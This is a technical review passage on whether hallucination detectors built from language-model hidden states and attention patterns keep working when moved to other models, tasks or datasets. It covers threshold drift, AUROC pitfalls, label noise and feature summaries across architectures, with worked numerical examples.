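A transferred detector with a same-model score of *S* beats a baseline with a score of *B* only if it retains more than (*B* − 0.5)/(*S* − 0.5) of its same-model margin above 0.5. Perplexity averaged about 0.65 in Deng and colleagues' cross-family tests. To beat that baseline, a detector with a same-model score of 0.75 must retain more than 60% of its margin, while one with a score of 0.90 must retain more than about 38%. The tester has to recompute the baseline for each target model because models differ in how well their probabilities track their errors.

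### Why a threshold can fail when AUROC survives

A deployed detector flags answers using a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works on the target model. Suppose that on the source model, correct answers score 0 on average and hallucinated answers score 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The developer flags every answer that scores above 1. On the target model, all scores shift up or down by the same amount.

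| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 98% | 50% |

A linear probe can easily produce such a shift. If the target's mean hidden state differs from the source's by a vector **d**, the mean score of a probe with weights **w** shifts by **w** · **d** before the logistic function is applied. The ranking can stay the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place.

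*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer experiment in which false positives rose sharply. HALMES detects signs that a vision-language model, which writes text about an image, is about to mention an object that isn't in the image. When the risk seems high, it switches on contrastive decoding, a correction that compares the model's predictions with those it makes from a distorted input. Applying this correction to every token can damage good descriptions, so false positives can make the output worse.

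For each token, HALMES records the share of attention that each of 1,152 heads gives to the image, plus four summary figures, such as how widely the attention is spread. It then computes five statistics of each feature over a stretch of text, including the mean and trend, and feeds the resulting 5,780 values to a small neural network. Hu and colleagues trained the network on captions that the model wrote for 5,000 photographs, using the text before each noun. The labels came from an automatic check of the captions against the objects annotated in each photograph.

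One experiment swapped a detector trained on Qwen3VL-8B with one trained on InternVL3.5-8B. Both models have 36 layers with 32 heads each, so each detector runs on the other model unchanged. The models may match because they are built on the same language model, which would make this an easier test than moving a detector between model families.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Retained share | Recall | False positive rate |
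|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL | Qwen3VL | 0.913 | – | 86.39% | 12.93% |
| InternVL3.5 | InternVL3.5 | 0.905 | – | 87.20% | 19.94% |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3VL | 0.800 | 73% | 82.67% | 34.22% |
| Qwen3VL | InternVL3.5 | 0.857 | 88% | 92.86% | 33.63% |

The detector that moved from Qwen3VL to InternVL3.5 retained 88%, the same share as the MATH-500 probes, but it raised a false alarm on a third of the normal segments. It also had higher recall than InternVL3.5's own detector. Both rates rise when scores drift upwards and the threshold stays fixed, and Hu and colleagues also conclude that the detector triggers too readily. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also lower recall. Under the bell-curve model above, an AUROC of 0.857 allows a recall of only about 75% at a false positive rate of 20%. When the detector moved from InternVL3.5 to Qwen3VL, recall fell while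 false positives rose, and changing the threshold cannot correct both.

False alarms at this rate could cancel the detector's benefit. For normal use, Hu and colleagues use labelled validation data to choose thresholds that give the highest recall while keeping the false positive rate within a set limit. When they raised this limit from 5% to 10% in a test on Qwen3VL, the share of responses containing a hallucination rose from 31% to 46%.

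AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use, so recall at a low false positive rate can fall further than AUROC, even with an ideal threshold. Bakker and Louizos used the target's labels to find the threshold that gave a false positive rate of 10%, then measured recall there. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, transfer lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 and recall from 82.0% to 63.5%.

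### Resetting the threshold without labels

A developer can collect scores from the target model without labelling any answers. The simplest way to use these scores is to set the threshold so that it flags the same share of answers as on the source model. In the bell-curve example, if 20% of the source model's answers are hallucinated, the threshold flags 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 16%, or about 30% of all answers. Flagging the highest-scoring 30% of the target's answers corrects for any shift or stretch that affects all scores alike, provided that the target hallucinates as often as the source. Otherwise, the threshold will be in the wrong place.

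| Target's error rate | Share flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 91% | 26% |
| 20% | 30% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 56% | 3% |

You can't tell from unlabelled scores which row applies. A higher average score may mean that the target model makes more errors, or only that its hidden states have shifted. The shape of the distribution helps only if the detector separates right answers from wrong ones well. With equal numbers of each, the scores form two peaks only when the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

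To set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate, the developer needs some answers known to be correct. A modest sample may be enough. With 100 such answers and a threshold meant to give 10% false positives, the false positive rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. The tester should then report the result as transfer with a labelled threshold, because it is no longer zero-shot.

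### Differences between the models' answers

The target's error rate also affects how much a developer can trust a warning. Among solutions that reached 128 tokens on MATH-500, 57% of Llama-3.1-8B's were wrong, compared with 15% of Qwen3-4B's. A detector that flags 84% of wrong solutions and 16% of correct ones would be right in 87% of its warnings about Llama but only 48% of those about Qwen, even though its AUROC could be the same for both.

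Pooling both models' answers before computing AUROC can inflate the score of a detector that recognises which model wrote an answer. A detector that did only this, and called every Llama answer wrong, would score about 0.73 on an equal mix of the two models' answers. Computing AUROC within each model and then averaging avoids this problem.

AUROC is also noisy when the model rarely errs. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's completions on BeaverTails were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. Bakker and Louizos's transferred probe scored 0.575 there, with a standard error of 0.126. One test set for OLMo-3-7B contained no unsafe completions, so its AUROC was undefined.

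Errors in automatic labels can make a detector look as if it failed to transfer. Many studies mark an answer as wrong when it doesn't match a reference string, and a wordy model fails this check more often. Suppose 30% of the target's "hallucinations" are really correct answers in unexpected wording, and the detector scores them like other correct answers. When one of them is paired with a correct answer, the detector ranks the pair as labeled only half the time, so a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The retained share appears to fall by 30%, although the detector works as well as before. A detector trained on the target may learn which wording fails the check, which would widen the apparent gap between it and the transferred detector.

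Even careful grading groups different kinds of failure together. Bakker and Louizos's grader accepts equivalent fractions and decimals, but it marks a solution wrong if it reaches the 4,096-token limit before finishing. For a model that writes long solutions, some of the errors are therefore unfinished solutions. Checking a sample of each model's labels by hand would show whether the grader grades all the models' solutions consistently.

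Shared questions can make transfer look better than it is. If all models tend to get the same questions wrong, a detector can score well by recognising hard questions, without using any information about the answer. Keeping test questions out of the training data prevents memorisation but not this shortcut. A useful check is to train a classifier to predict the source models' errors from the question text alone. If it performs as well as the transferred detector on the target model, the internals have added little.

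### Changing the dataset on a fixed model

In a cross-model test, a detector's failure on new data can look like a failure to transfer between models. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) first examined what detectors learn from RAGTruth, a benchmark that covers question answering, summarisation and writing text from structured data. Hallucinations appeared in 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses to the structured-data task, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summarisation.

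A rule that flags every response to the structured-data task, and nothing else, scored 0.712 on the whole benchmark. SAPLMA scored 0.704. ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention to the supplied text with changes made by the feed-forward layers, scored 0.732. But it scored only 0.395, 0.577 and 0.636 on the three tasks separately, so much of its overall score apparently came from telling the tasks apart.

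Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors fitted to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, with Llama-2-7B throughout.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.699 | 0.503 |

The mixture of tasks doesn't account for the whole drop. A logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question answering scored 0.69 on that task and 0.51 on SQuAD, although both involve answering questions about supplied text.

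In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters across six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and the detection of vulnerable code. For each question, they recorded how strongly every neuron in the feed-forward layers contributed to the model's computation. For each domain in each model, they trained a logistic regression that keeps only a small subset of the neurons. They tested each classifier on all six domains of its own model, giving 36 combinations of training and test domains per model.

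The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the classifiers lost 78% of their discriminative power across domains (1 − 0.063/0.283). Vaddi and Vaddi report a loss of about 28% because they divide the raw AUROCs. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722. At the other extreme, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement for Nemotron-4B, which means it ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

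Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, but their design leaves other explanations open. The domains differ in answer format as well as subject, and the labels came from string matching, so an "error" could be a wrong fact in one domain and a wrong sentiment label in another. A classifier might also learn that one answer option is usually wrong, which need not hold in the next domain. Some test sets were tiny, with as few as 26 examples. The large average gap is convincing evidence that these detectors don't transfer between domains, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

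A cross-model study needs to change the model and the dataset separately before changing both. Bakker and Louizos allow this comparison in mathematics by training all probes on MATH problems and testing them on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a different set of problems.

| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| New model | 0.780 | 0.705 |

The detector's performance fell by 0.038 when only the model changed, by 0.065 when only the dataset changed, and by 0.113 when both changed. Researchers who reported only the last figure might attribute the drop to the new model, when most of it came from the new questions. Some of the dataset's effect may be due to GSM8K, where the models are right 91% of the time and their few errors may be harder to spot. Training a probe on GSM8K answers from the same model would separate that difficulty from the loss caused by the transfer.

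### Checklist for reading a transfer claim

- Whose internals does the detector read, and which model wrote the answers?
- Did the training models include a relative of the target?
- Did anyone use target labels to choose the layer, the source model, the direction of the score or the threshold?
- Is the same-model score for the same kind of detector, on the same answers?
- Does the transferred detector beat the best training-free baseline on each target?
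- What are its recall and false positive rate at a threshold fixed in advance?
- How many wrong answers does each test set contain, and how did the researchers label them?
- Did the researchers change the model and the dataset one at a time?

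## Attention features when head counts and depths differ

A developer can move an attention-based detector to a model with a different number of heads in two ways. One is to learn a map that reconstructs the old model's heads from the new model's, which has worked between two sizes of Llama-2. The other is to replace the per-head inputs with summaries that can be computed for any model, such as an average over all heads. These summaries discard information, and a detector built on them scored at chance in Deng and colleagues' cross-family tests.

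### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues call their detector Lookback Lens, after the feature it reads. For each head, the lookback ratio compares the attention that an average context token receives with the attention that an average generated token receives. Suppose the context has *N* tokens, the model has generated *n* tokens so far, and the head gives token *j* a weight of α<sub>*j*</sub>. Then

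*A*<sub>context</sub> = (1/*N*) × the sum of α<sub>*j*</sub> over the context

*A*<sub>new</sub> = (1/*n*) × the sum of α<sub>*j*</sub> over the generated tokens

lookback ratio = *A*<sub>context</sub> / (*A*<sub>context</sub> + *A*<sub>new</sub>)

Averaging attention per token changes the ratio considerably. With 100 context tokens and 10 generated ones, a head that gives 60% of its attention to the context averages 0.006 per context token and 0.04 per generated token, so its ratio is only 0.13. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, whatever the lengths. This helps with transfer, because two tokenisers split the same document into different numbers of tokens.

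Many heads put a large weight on the first token of the input, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Because that token belongs to the context, the ratio counts this weight as attention to the document. Two models with sinks of different strengths could therefore have different ratios even if they use the document equally well.

Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text before classifying it. To train the detector, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. They split the responses at GPT-4o's marks into predefined spans, each wholly supported or wholly hallucinated. They also took every run of eight tokens as a sliding window and labelled it hallucinated if it overlapped a marked passage.

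A deployed detector has to use windows because nobody has marked the spans in advance, and detection is much harder with windows. On the 7B model, a detector trained on question answering scored 0.853 on summaries with predefined spans but 0.661 with windows.

### Reconstructing one model's heads from another's

The heads of Llama-2-13B-Chat have no obvious pairing with those of the 7B model, so Chuang and colleagues moved the detector in three steps:

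1. Run both models on text that the 7B model wrote, and record each head's average lookback ratio. Each text gives a list **u** of 1,024 numbers from the 7B model and a list **v** of 1,600 numbers from the 13B model.
2. Use ordinary least squares to find the matrix *M* and constants **c** that bring *M***v** + **c** as close as possible to **u** over the training texts.
3. For a new text, compute *M***v** + **c** from the 13B model's heads and pass the result to the 7B classifier.

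Each reconstructed head is a weighted combination of all 1,600 heads in the larger model, so the order of the heads doesn't matter and a head doesn't need a single counterpart. The fitting needs no labels, but it requires a working copy of the old model. The two Llama models share a tokeniser, so their spans line up token by token. For models from different families, the developer would have to match spans by their characters.

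*M* contains about 1.6 million weights, but the algebra is simpler than that number suggests. The 7B classifier computes **w** · **u** + *b* before applying the logistic function. With the reconstructed heads, this becomes

**w** · (*M***v** + **c**) + *b* = (*M*<sup>T</sup>**w**) · **v** + (**w** · **c** + *b*)

The right-hand side is a linear detector with one weight for each of the 13B model's heads. Ordinary least squares is also linear in its target values, so regressing the 7B detector's output directly on **v** gives exactly the same result. Mapping the heads is therefore equivalent to training a 13B detector to reproduce the 7B detector's output on shared text. A developer can skip the 1,024 intermediate reconstructions and check the fit without labels by comparing the two detectors' outputs on held-out texts.

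The scores below compare the moved detector with one trained on the 13B model's own attention.

| Training task and test task | Text units | Trained on 13B | Moved from 7B | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, then summaries | Predefined spans | 0.840 | 0.735 | 69% |
| Summaries, then questions | Predefined spans | 0.843 | 0.782 | 82% |
| Questions, then new questions | Predefined spans | 0.933 | 0.806 | 71% |
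| Questions, then summaries | Sliding windows | 0.604 | 0.588 | 85% |
| Summaries, then questions | Sliding windows | 0.608 | 0.605 | 97% |
| Questions, then new questions | Sliding windows | 0.637 | 0.624 | 91% |

With predefined spans, the moved detector is clearly useful but loses up to about a third of its margin above chance. Chuang and colleagues write that the results come closer to the same-model ones when the task stays the same. With predefined spans, keeping the same task gives the highest score, 0.806, but also the widest gap from the same-model result, 0.127. The detector retains a high share of its margin with sliding windows, but this means little because even the 13B model's own detector scores at most 0.137 above chance.

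These tests also differ from a real change of model because the 13B model read text that the 7B model wrote, so the labels apparently describe the 7B model's mistakes. Chuang and colleagues themselves argue that attention is more meaningful when the model reading a text also wrote it.

The same detail weakens the practical case for mapping. If a developer still has the labelled 7B texts, they can run the 13B model on them and train a new classifier with the existing labels. The column for detectors trained on 13B seems to report the results of this approach, and its values are higher in every row. Mapping is more useful when the old detector and the old model are still available but the labelled texts aren't, for example because they contained private documents.

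A second experiment did use text that the 13B model wrote. At each step, the model sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selected the one it scored as best supported. On XSum, another collection of news articles, GPT-4o judged 52.9% of the summaries that the 13B model wrote without this guidance to be correct. The detector from the 7B model reduced the share of hallucinated summaries by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 9.6 points on the 7B model itself.

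Chuang and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they used a detector trained on the 7B model's summaries to guide the 13B model in answering questions. But guidance tests a detector only indirectly, because even an accurate detector can't help when all eight continuations are wrong.

The regression could overfit. It estimates 1,601 values for each reconstructed head, and the summarisation set has only 1,000 articles. With fewer than 1,601 examples, least squares can usually reproduce the training values exactly, even if the two models' heads are unrelated. Cutting responses into spans gives more examples, but spans from one response tend to resemble each other. Chuang and colleagues used a standard regression with no penalty on large weights. A developer repeating the method could add a penalty and choose its strength using unlabelled texts left out of the fitting.

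This evidence covers only two sizes of Llama-2. Someone could use the same procedure to reconstruct Llama's heads from Qwen's, but success within Llama-2 doesn't show that this would work.

### Summaries that ignore the order of heads

A mean over heads has the same number of values in every model, and reordering the heads doesn't change it. The same is true of the standard deviation and the quantiles, such as the value that 90% of heads fall below. A developer can compute these statistics without running the old model or fitting anything.

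Summaries that ignore the order of heads can lose the difference between a supported answer and a hallucinated one. In the earlier two-head example, the supported answer had lookback shares of 0.8 and 0.3, and the hallucinated one had 0.3 and 0.8. Any such summary, including the mean (0.55), the standard deviation and the quantiles, is the same for both answers.

Summaries across heads, such as the mean, work when the heads' attention shares differ in the same direction between supported and hallucinated answers, or when some differ that way and the rest stay the same. For example, if two heads have shares of 0.8 and 0.5 for the supported answer and 0.3 and 0.5 for the hallucinated one, the means are 0.65 and 0.40, and swapping the heads changes neither mean.

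Real models seem to have some attention heads that attend more to the context during supported text and others that attend less. Lookback Lens reports both kinds, and a detector that uses either kind alone performs worse than one that uses both. Averaging all the heads cancels part of the signal.

The maximum over heads also has a fixed size, but its value tends to rise with the number of heads, so it is unsafe to carry between models. If each head independently exceeds some threshold 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of *H* heads exceeds it is 1 − 0.99<sup>*H*</sup>.

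| Heads | Chance that the maximum exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 32 | 27.5% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 1,024 | Over 99.9% |

Heads in a real layer aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction. A detector that learned to treat a high maximum as a warning on a model with 32 heads per layer would raise too many alarms on a model with 64, even if the individual heads behaved identically. The 90th percentile doesn't have this problem because its expected value stays roughly the same. It falls near the third- or fourth-highest of 32 heads and the sixth- or seventh-highest of 64.

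### Layers, text length and scale

Averaging over heads leaves one value per layer, but the number of layers still varies between models. A developer can resample these values at fixed relative depths. A relative depth usually falls between two layers, so its value is a weighted average of theirs. At a relative depth of 0.45, a 32-layer model gives position 13.95, so the value is 5% of layer 13's and 95% of layer 14's. A 28-layer model gives position 12.15, so the value is 85% of layer 12's and 15% of layer 13's. Sampling eight depths and keeping the mean, standard deviation and two quantiles at each would give 32 inputs for any model. Resampling makes the lists the same length, but it can't help if the useful layers lie at different relative depths, as they did for the hidden states of Mistral and Qwen.

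Some features also change in size with depth. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, measure how a model's attention to an image shifts from one layer to the next as it names an object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image takes up 576 tokens. They average the attention over all heads in each layer, normalise it to sum to 1, and compare adjacent layers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

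*K*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) / *p*<sub>*i*−1</sub>(*x*))

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the share of layer *i*'s image attention that goes to image token *x*. The divergence is 0 if the attention doesn't move. In an image with only two tokens, it would be 0.37 if the attention moved from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). The 32 layers give 31 of these values, which Wen and colleagues call drift.

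Resampling drift by relative depth isn't enough to make it comparable between models with different numbers of layers. For small changes in attention, the divergence used to measure drift grows with the square of the change. If a 64-layer model makes the same overall shift as a 32-layer one in about twice as many equal steps, each step is half as large and its drift is about a quarter. A detector moved from the 32-layer model to the 64-layer one would therefore receive drift values that indicate unusually stable attention at every layer. Rescaling each model's values would fix this simple case, but real layers don't change attention in equal steps.

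Reducing the sequence to a single number loses the location of the drift. Wen and colleagues found that, on 5,000 photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more drift for hallucinated objects than for real ones, mainly around layers 8 to 16. If a 28-layer model normally had equal drift across its 27 layer pairs, a 50% increase in nine of them would raise the average by only 17%. If drift normally varied between pairs and a pair outside those nine still had the largest drift after the increase, the maximum would not change.

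More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, summarize attention with a measure that depends on neither the number of heads nor the number of layers. A head's entropy, −Σ α<sub>*i*</sub> log α<sub>*i*</sub> for attention weights α<sub>*i*</sub> over *k* tokens, measures how widely it spreads its attention. They average entropy over the heads in each layer, then take the standard deviation across layers. Layer entropies of 2, 2, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1, but so do 2, 4, 2 and 4. The measure therefore reflects how much layers differ but not whether attention shifts gradually or erratically.

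More and Pawar tested attention entropies as features on mathematics problems with two Qwen2.5 models, training a logistic regression on each model's labelled answers. On MATH-500, these features gave an AUROC of 0.675 for the 1.5B model and 0.658 for the 3B model, compared with 0.626 and 0.582 for features based on output probabilities. On GSM8K, the gain for the 1.5B model was smaller, from 0.690 to 0.699. More and Pawar call the signal zero-shot because the entropies need no training, but these scores come from trained classifiers, and they didn't test whether a classifier trained on one model's answers works on the other's.

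Part of the gain could come from solution length. The highest possible entropy over *k* tokens is log *k*, which is 5.3 for 200 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. Longer solutions can therefore reach higher entropies, and models may write longer solutions to problems they get wrong. More and Pawar found that a high maximum entropy predicted failure, which fits either explanation.

Dividing each entropy by log *k*, where *k* is the number of tokens the head can attend to, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 at any length. But a head that attends to a few nearby tokens then scores lower as the text gets longer, even if its behaviour doesn't change. For example, a head that divides its attention equally among four tokens always has an entropy of 1.39, but it scores 0.26 with 200 tokens and 0.20 with 1,000. A simple way to check whether the attention features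 measure more than length is to train a classifier on length alone and see whether they improve on it.

A feature's mean and standard deviation can also differ between models. A developer can correct for this by collecting unlabelled answers from the target, subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the mean lookback ratio averages 0.40 on the source, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.55 on the target, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A value of 0.45 is one standard deviation above average on the source but one below on the target. A classifier trained on standardised source features would treat this target answer as below average.

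With a linear classifier, subtracting the target's means can correct a misplaced threshold but can't change the AUROC. Dividing by its standard deviations can change the AUROC, because it alters how much each feature counts relative to the others. Subtracting the means also hides part of any real difference in how often the two models hallucinate. Standardising can't fix a feature that rises with hallucination on one model and falls with it on the other.

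### How much information the summaries lose

In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compare a heavily summarised set of attention features with a richer one. They use four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) as observers of answers that other models wrote from supplied documents.

Volodichev and colleagues build their small feature set from heads chosen by function. They use induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what came next, so that the model can repeat it. A developer can look for such heads in any model by giving it repeated sequences, without labelling any answers. The researchers average the statistics of the strongest 1 to 32 of these heads, choosing the number on validation data, and keep seven features. Averaging only induction heads avoids some of the cancellation that comes from averaging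 unrelated heads.

The richer set records, separately for each head, how much attention the most-attended tokens receive from the answer. It then compresses all these values into 64 numbers using principal components, the directions in which the values vary most. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the four observers. F1 combines the share of hallucinations the detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

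| Dataset | Averages over selected heads, 7 inputs | Values from every head, 64 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HaluBench | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The richer feature set had higher F1 and AUROC in all 12 combinations of dataset and observer. Averaging explains only part of the gap, because the two sets also measure different things and have different numbers of inputs.

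The richer features, however, work only on the model they came from, because their principal components weight each head by its position. Volodichev and colleagues fit new components and a new classifier for each observer. The seven features are defined the same way on all four models, so a classifier trained on one model could run on another, but this experiment doesn't measure how well it would perform.

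In vision-language models, averaging over heads can work well. On captions of photographs, the detector by Wen and colleagues scored between 0.826 and 0.874 on three models, while DHCP, a competing detector that models the patterns of attention to the image, scored between 0.720 and 0.818. The scores of Wen and colleagues' detector don't depend on the averages alone, because it also hides the 30% of the image that the model attended to most, just before the largest drift, and measures how far the object's probability falls. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, output entropy alone scored 0.811, 0.808 and 0.832 on the three models, and the full detector scored 0.814, 0.825 and 0.811. Wen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model, so these results don't measure transfer either.

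### LapEigvals across model families

LapEigvals, a detector by Binkowski and colleagues, is the clearest test of whether attention summaries transfer between model families. It treats an attention map as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as link strengths. It summarizes the graph by the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that records how the nodes connect.

For example, suppose four tokens form two pairs, with links of strength 1 within each pair and two weaker links of strength ε joining the pairs into a ring. The normalised Laplacian is *I* − *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*WD*<sup>−1/2</sup>, where *W* is the matrix of link strengths and *D* is the diagonal matrix of each token's total link strength. Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and one of the others is 2ε/(1 + ε).

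| Strength of the links between pairs | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Two separate groups |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Two loosely joined groups |
| 1 | 1 | One evenly connected group |

A small second eigenvalue means that attention stays within separate groups of tokens. Renumbering the tokens doesn't change the eigenvalue, and its definition doesn't use hidden-state coordinates.

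To use the method across models, Deng and colleagues took the same number of layers from each model, at matching relative depths, and the same number of answer tokens. For each head, they made the links symmetric and computed the smallest eigenvalues after the zero eigenvalue. They then took the mean and standard deviation over the heads in each layer. The resulting feature list has the same length for every model and does not depend on the order of heads, which removes the shape mismatches.

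In the cross-family tests, this version averaged 0.498 over all targets and benchmarks. Its scores varied slightly with the benchmark rather than the target. On the six Llama and Qwen targets, it scored 0.52 to 0.53 on tool use and 0.47 to 0.49 on programming.

The summaries may have lost too much information, since the original LapEigvals keeps each head's eigenvalues separate. Deng and colleagues say that they made their changes only to get the method to run and that these shouldn't count as improvements. But information loss is probably not the whole explanation, because the trained detectors scored well above chance when only the benchmark changed. If LapEigvals used the same summaries there, the summaries do contain some signal, and the relation between the eigenvalues and hallucination fails to carry over to another model. In that case, the classifier may have learned that loosely connected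 groups of tokens indicate hallucination, when the opposite holds on the next model.

This result is compatible with the partial success of Lookback Lens. Chuang's team stayed within one model family and fitted a map between the models, while Deng's team moved between families and fitted nothing on the target model. The features also differed, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered. But they show that equal input lengths aren't enough for transfer, as was also the case with padded hidden states.

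### RAUQ and INTRYGUE

A score with a fixed formula avoids this problem, because it has no trained classifier to move. RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), by Vazhentsev and colleagues, is based on an observation about a small number of heads. In these heads, a token's attention to the token just before it tends to fall when the model is going wrong. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, describe the calculation:

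1. In each layer, choose the head that gives the most attention, on average, to the previous token.
2. Go through the answer and compute a confidence for each token, *c*<sub>*t*</sub> = α*p*<sub>*t*</sub> + (1 − α)*a*<sub>*t*</sub>*c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. Here *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token's probability, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and α is a constant between 0 and 1.
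3. Average −log *c*<sub>*t*</sub> over the answer to get the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers.

Suppose α is 0.5, the first token has a confidence of 0.90, and the second has a probability of 0.80. If the chosen head gives the first token a weight of 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.67, and the layer's uncertainty is 0.25. If the weight is 0.2, the confidence falls to 0.49 and the uncertainty rises to 0.41, although both token probabilities are the same.

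RAUQ works with any number of heads because it chooses heads by their behaviour, without labels, but a threshold set on one model may not suit another. A model whose chosen heads normally give the previous token a weight of 0.8 will have lower uncertainty scores throughout than one whose heads give it 0.4. RAUQ also takes a maximum both when choosing heads and in its last step, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of candidates. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of exceeding a threshold, at least one would exceed it in 27.5% of answers with 32 layers and 55% with 80. These differences between models don't affect how RAUQ ranks answers within one model.

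Hajji and colleagues tried several changes on six models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen series, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They replaced the chosen head with a mean over all heads, and the attention to the previous token with the average attention to the input tokens or to all earlier tokens. They report that averaging over the input tokens is better for detecting answers that contradict the supplied text, while sampling several answers is better for detecting errors about the world.

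Taken literally, though, the formulas for these averages mean that attention barely affects the ranking. A head's weights sum to 1, so with a 200-token input, the average weight per input token is at most 0.005. The second term in step 2 is then nearly zero, so *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is close to α*p*<sub>*t*</sub> and the ranking is almost the same as perplexity's. Short inputs or very improbable tokens would be exceptions. The lookback ratio doesn't have this problem because it divides one per-token average by the sum of two.

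INTRYGUE, by Kuleshova and colleagues, is designed for answers based on retrieved documents. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over several words. It then uses the activity of induction heads to determine how much that entropy counts as a warning. A developer moving it to another model has to find the induction heads again, but doesn't have to match each one to a head in the original model.

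Volodichev and colleagues test whether published attention detectors transfer between the six domains of HaluBench, a collection of answers with supporting documents. They compute every detector from a single pass of Qwen3-8B over each answer. Because they use only one model, even a perfect result would not show that a detector works on another model.

A detector can also score well on the unfiltered HaluBench data by using word frequencies in the answers. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered the dataset, a simple word-frequency classifier given only the answer reached an AUROC of 0.84. An attention detector that scores 0.80 on the unfiltered data does worse than this baseline and may have learned little about hallucination.

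## Describing answers by their distance to shared examples

A hidden state's coordinates mean little outside the model that produced it, but its position relative to other hidden states may be similar across models. For example, two models with different widths and orientations could both place a new question near example 12 and far from example 40. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) use this idea to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of shared examples, the anchors. They call the resulting list of numbers a relative representation. Bakker and Louizos use such lists as the input to probes that they transfer between language models.

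### Angles to anchors

Let **h**(*x*) be a model's hidden state for an example *x*, and let *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*k*</sub> be the anchors. The relative representation is

*r*(*x*) = (*s*(**h**(*x*), **h**(*a*<sub>1</sub>)), …, *s*(**h**(*x*), **h**(*a*<sub>*k*</sub>)))

where *s* compares two states of the same model. Moschella and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the states, and Bakker and Louizos use the angle itself, arccos(**u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖‖**v**‖)). Every model gets a list of *k* numbers, and the twelfth number always refers to the twelfth anchor.

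Suppose a model of width two has one answer and two anchors. The table shows what happens to the angles in a second model whose states differ from the first model's in one of three ways.

| Difference in the second model | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Answer | Angles to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.73, 1) | 30° and 60° |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 30° and 60° |
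| Second coordinate tripled | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1.73, 3) | 60° and 30° |
| (1, 1) added to every state | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2.73, 2) | 10° and 27° |

The rotation changes every coordinate but leaves both angles unchanged. Reflecting the space, or multiplying all coordinates by the same positive number, also keeps the angles the same.

Unequal stretching changes the angles. After the second coordinate triples, the answer is closer to anchor 2 than to anchor 1, so a probe that compares the two angles gives the opposite classification. Shifting the mean brings the angles closer together. If the shift were (10, 10), they would be about 1° and 5°, and a probe trained on angles of 30° and 60° would receive values unlike any in its training data.

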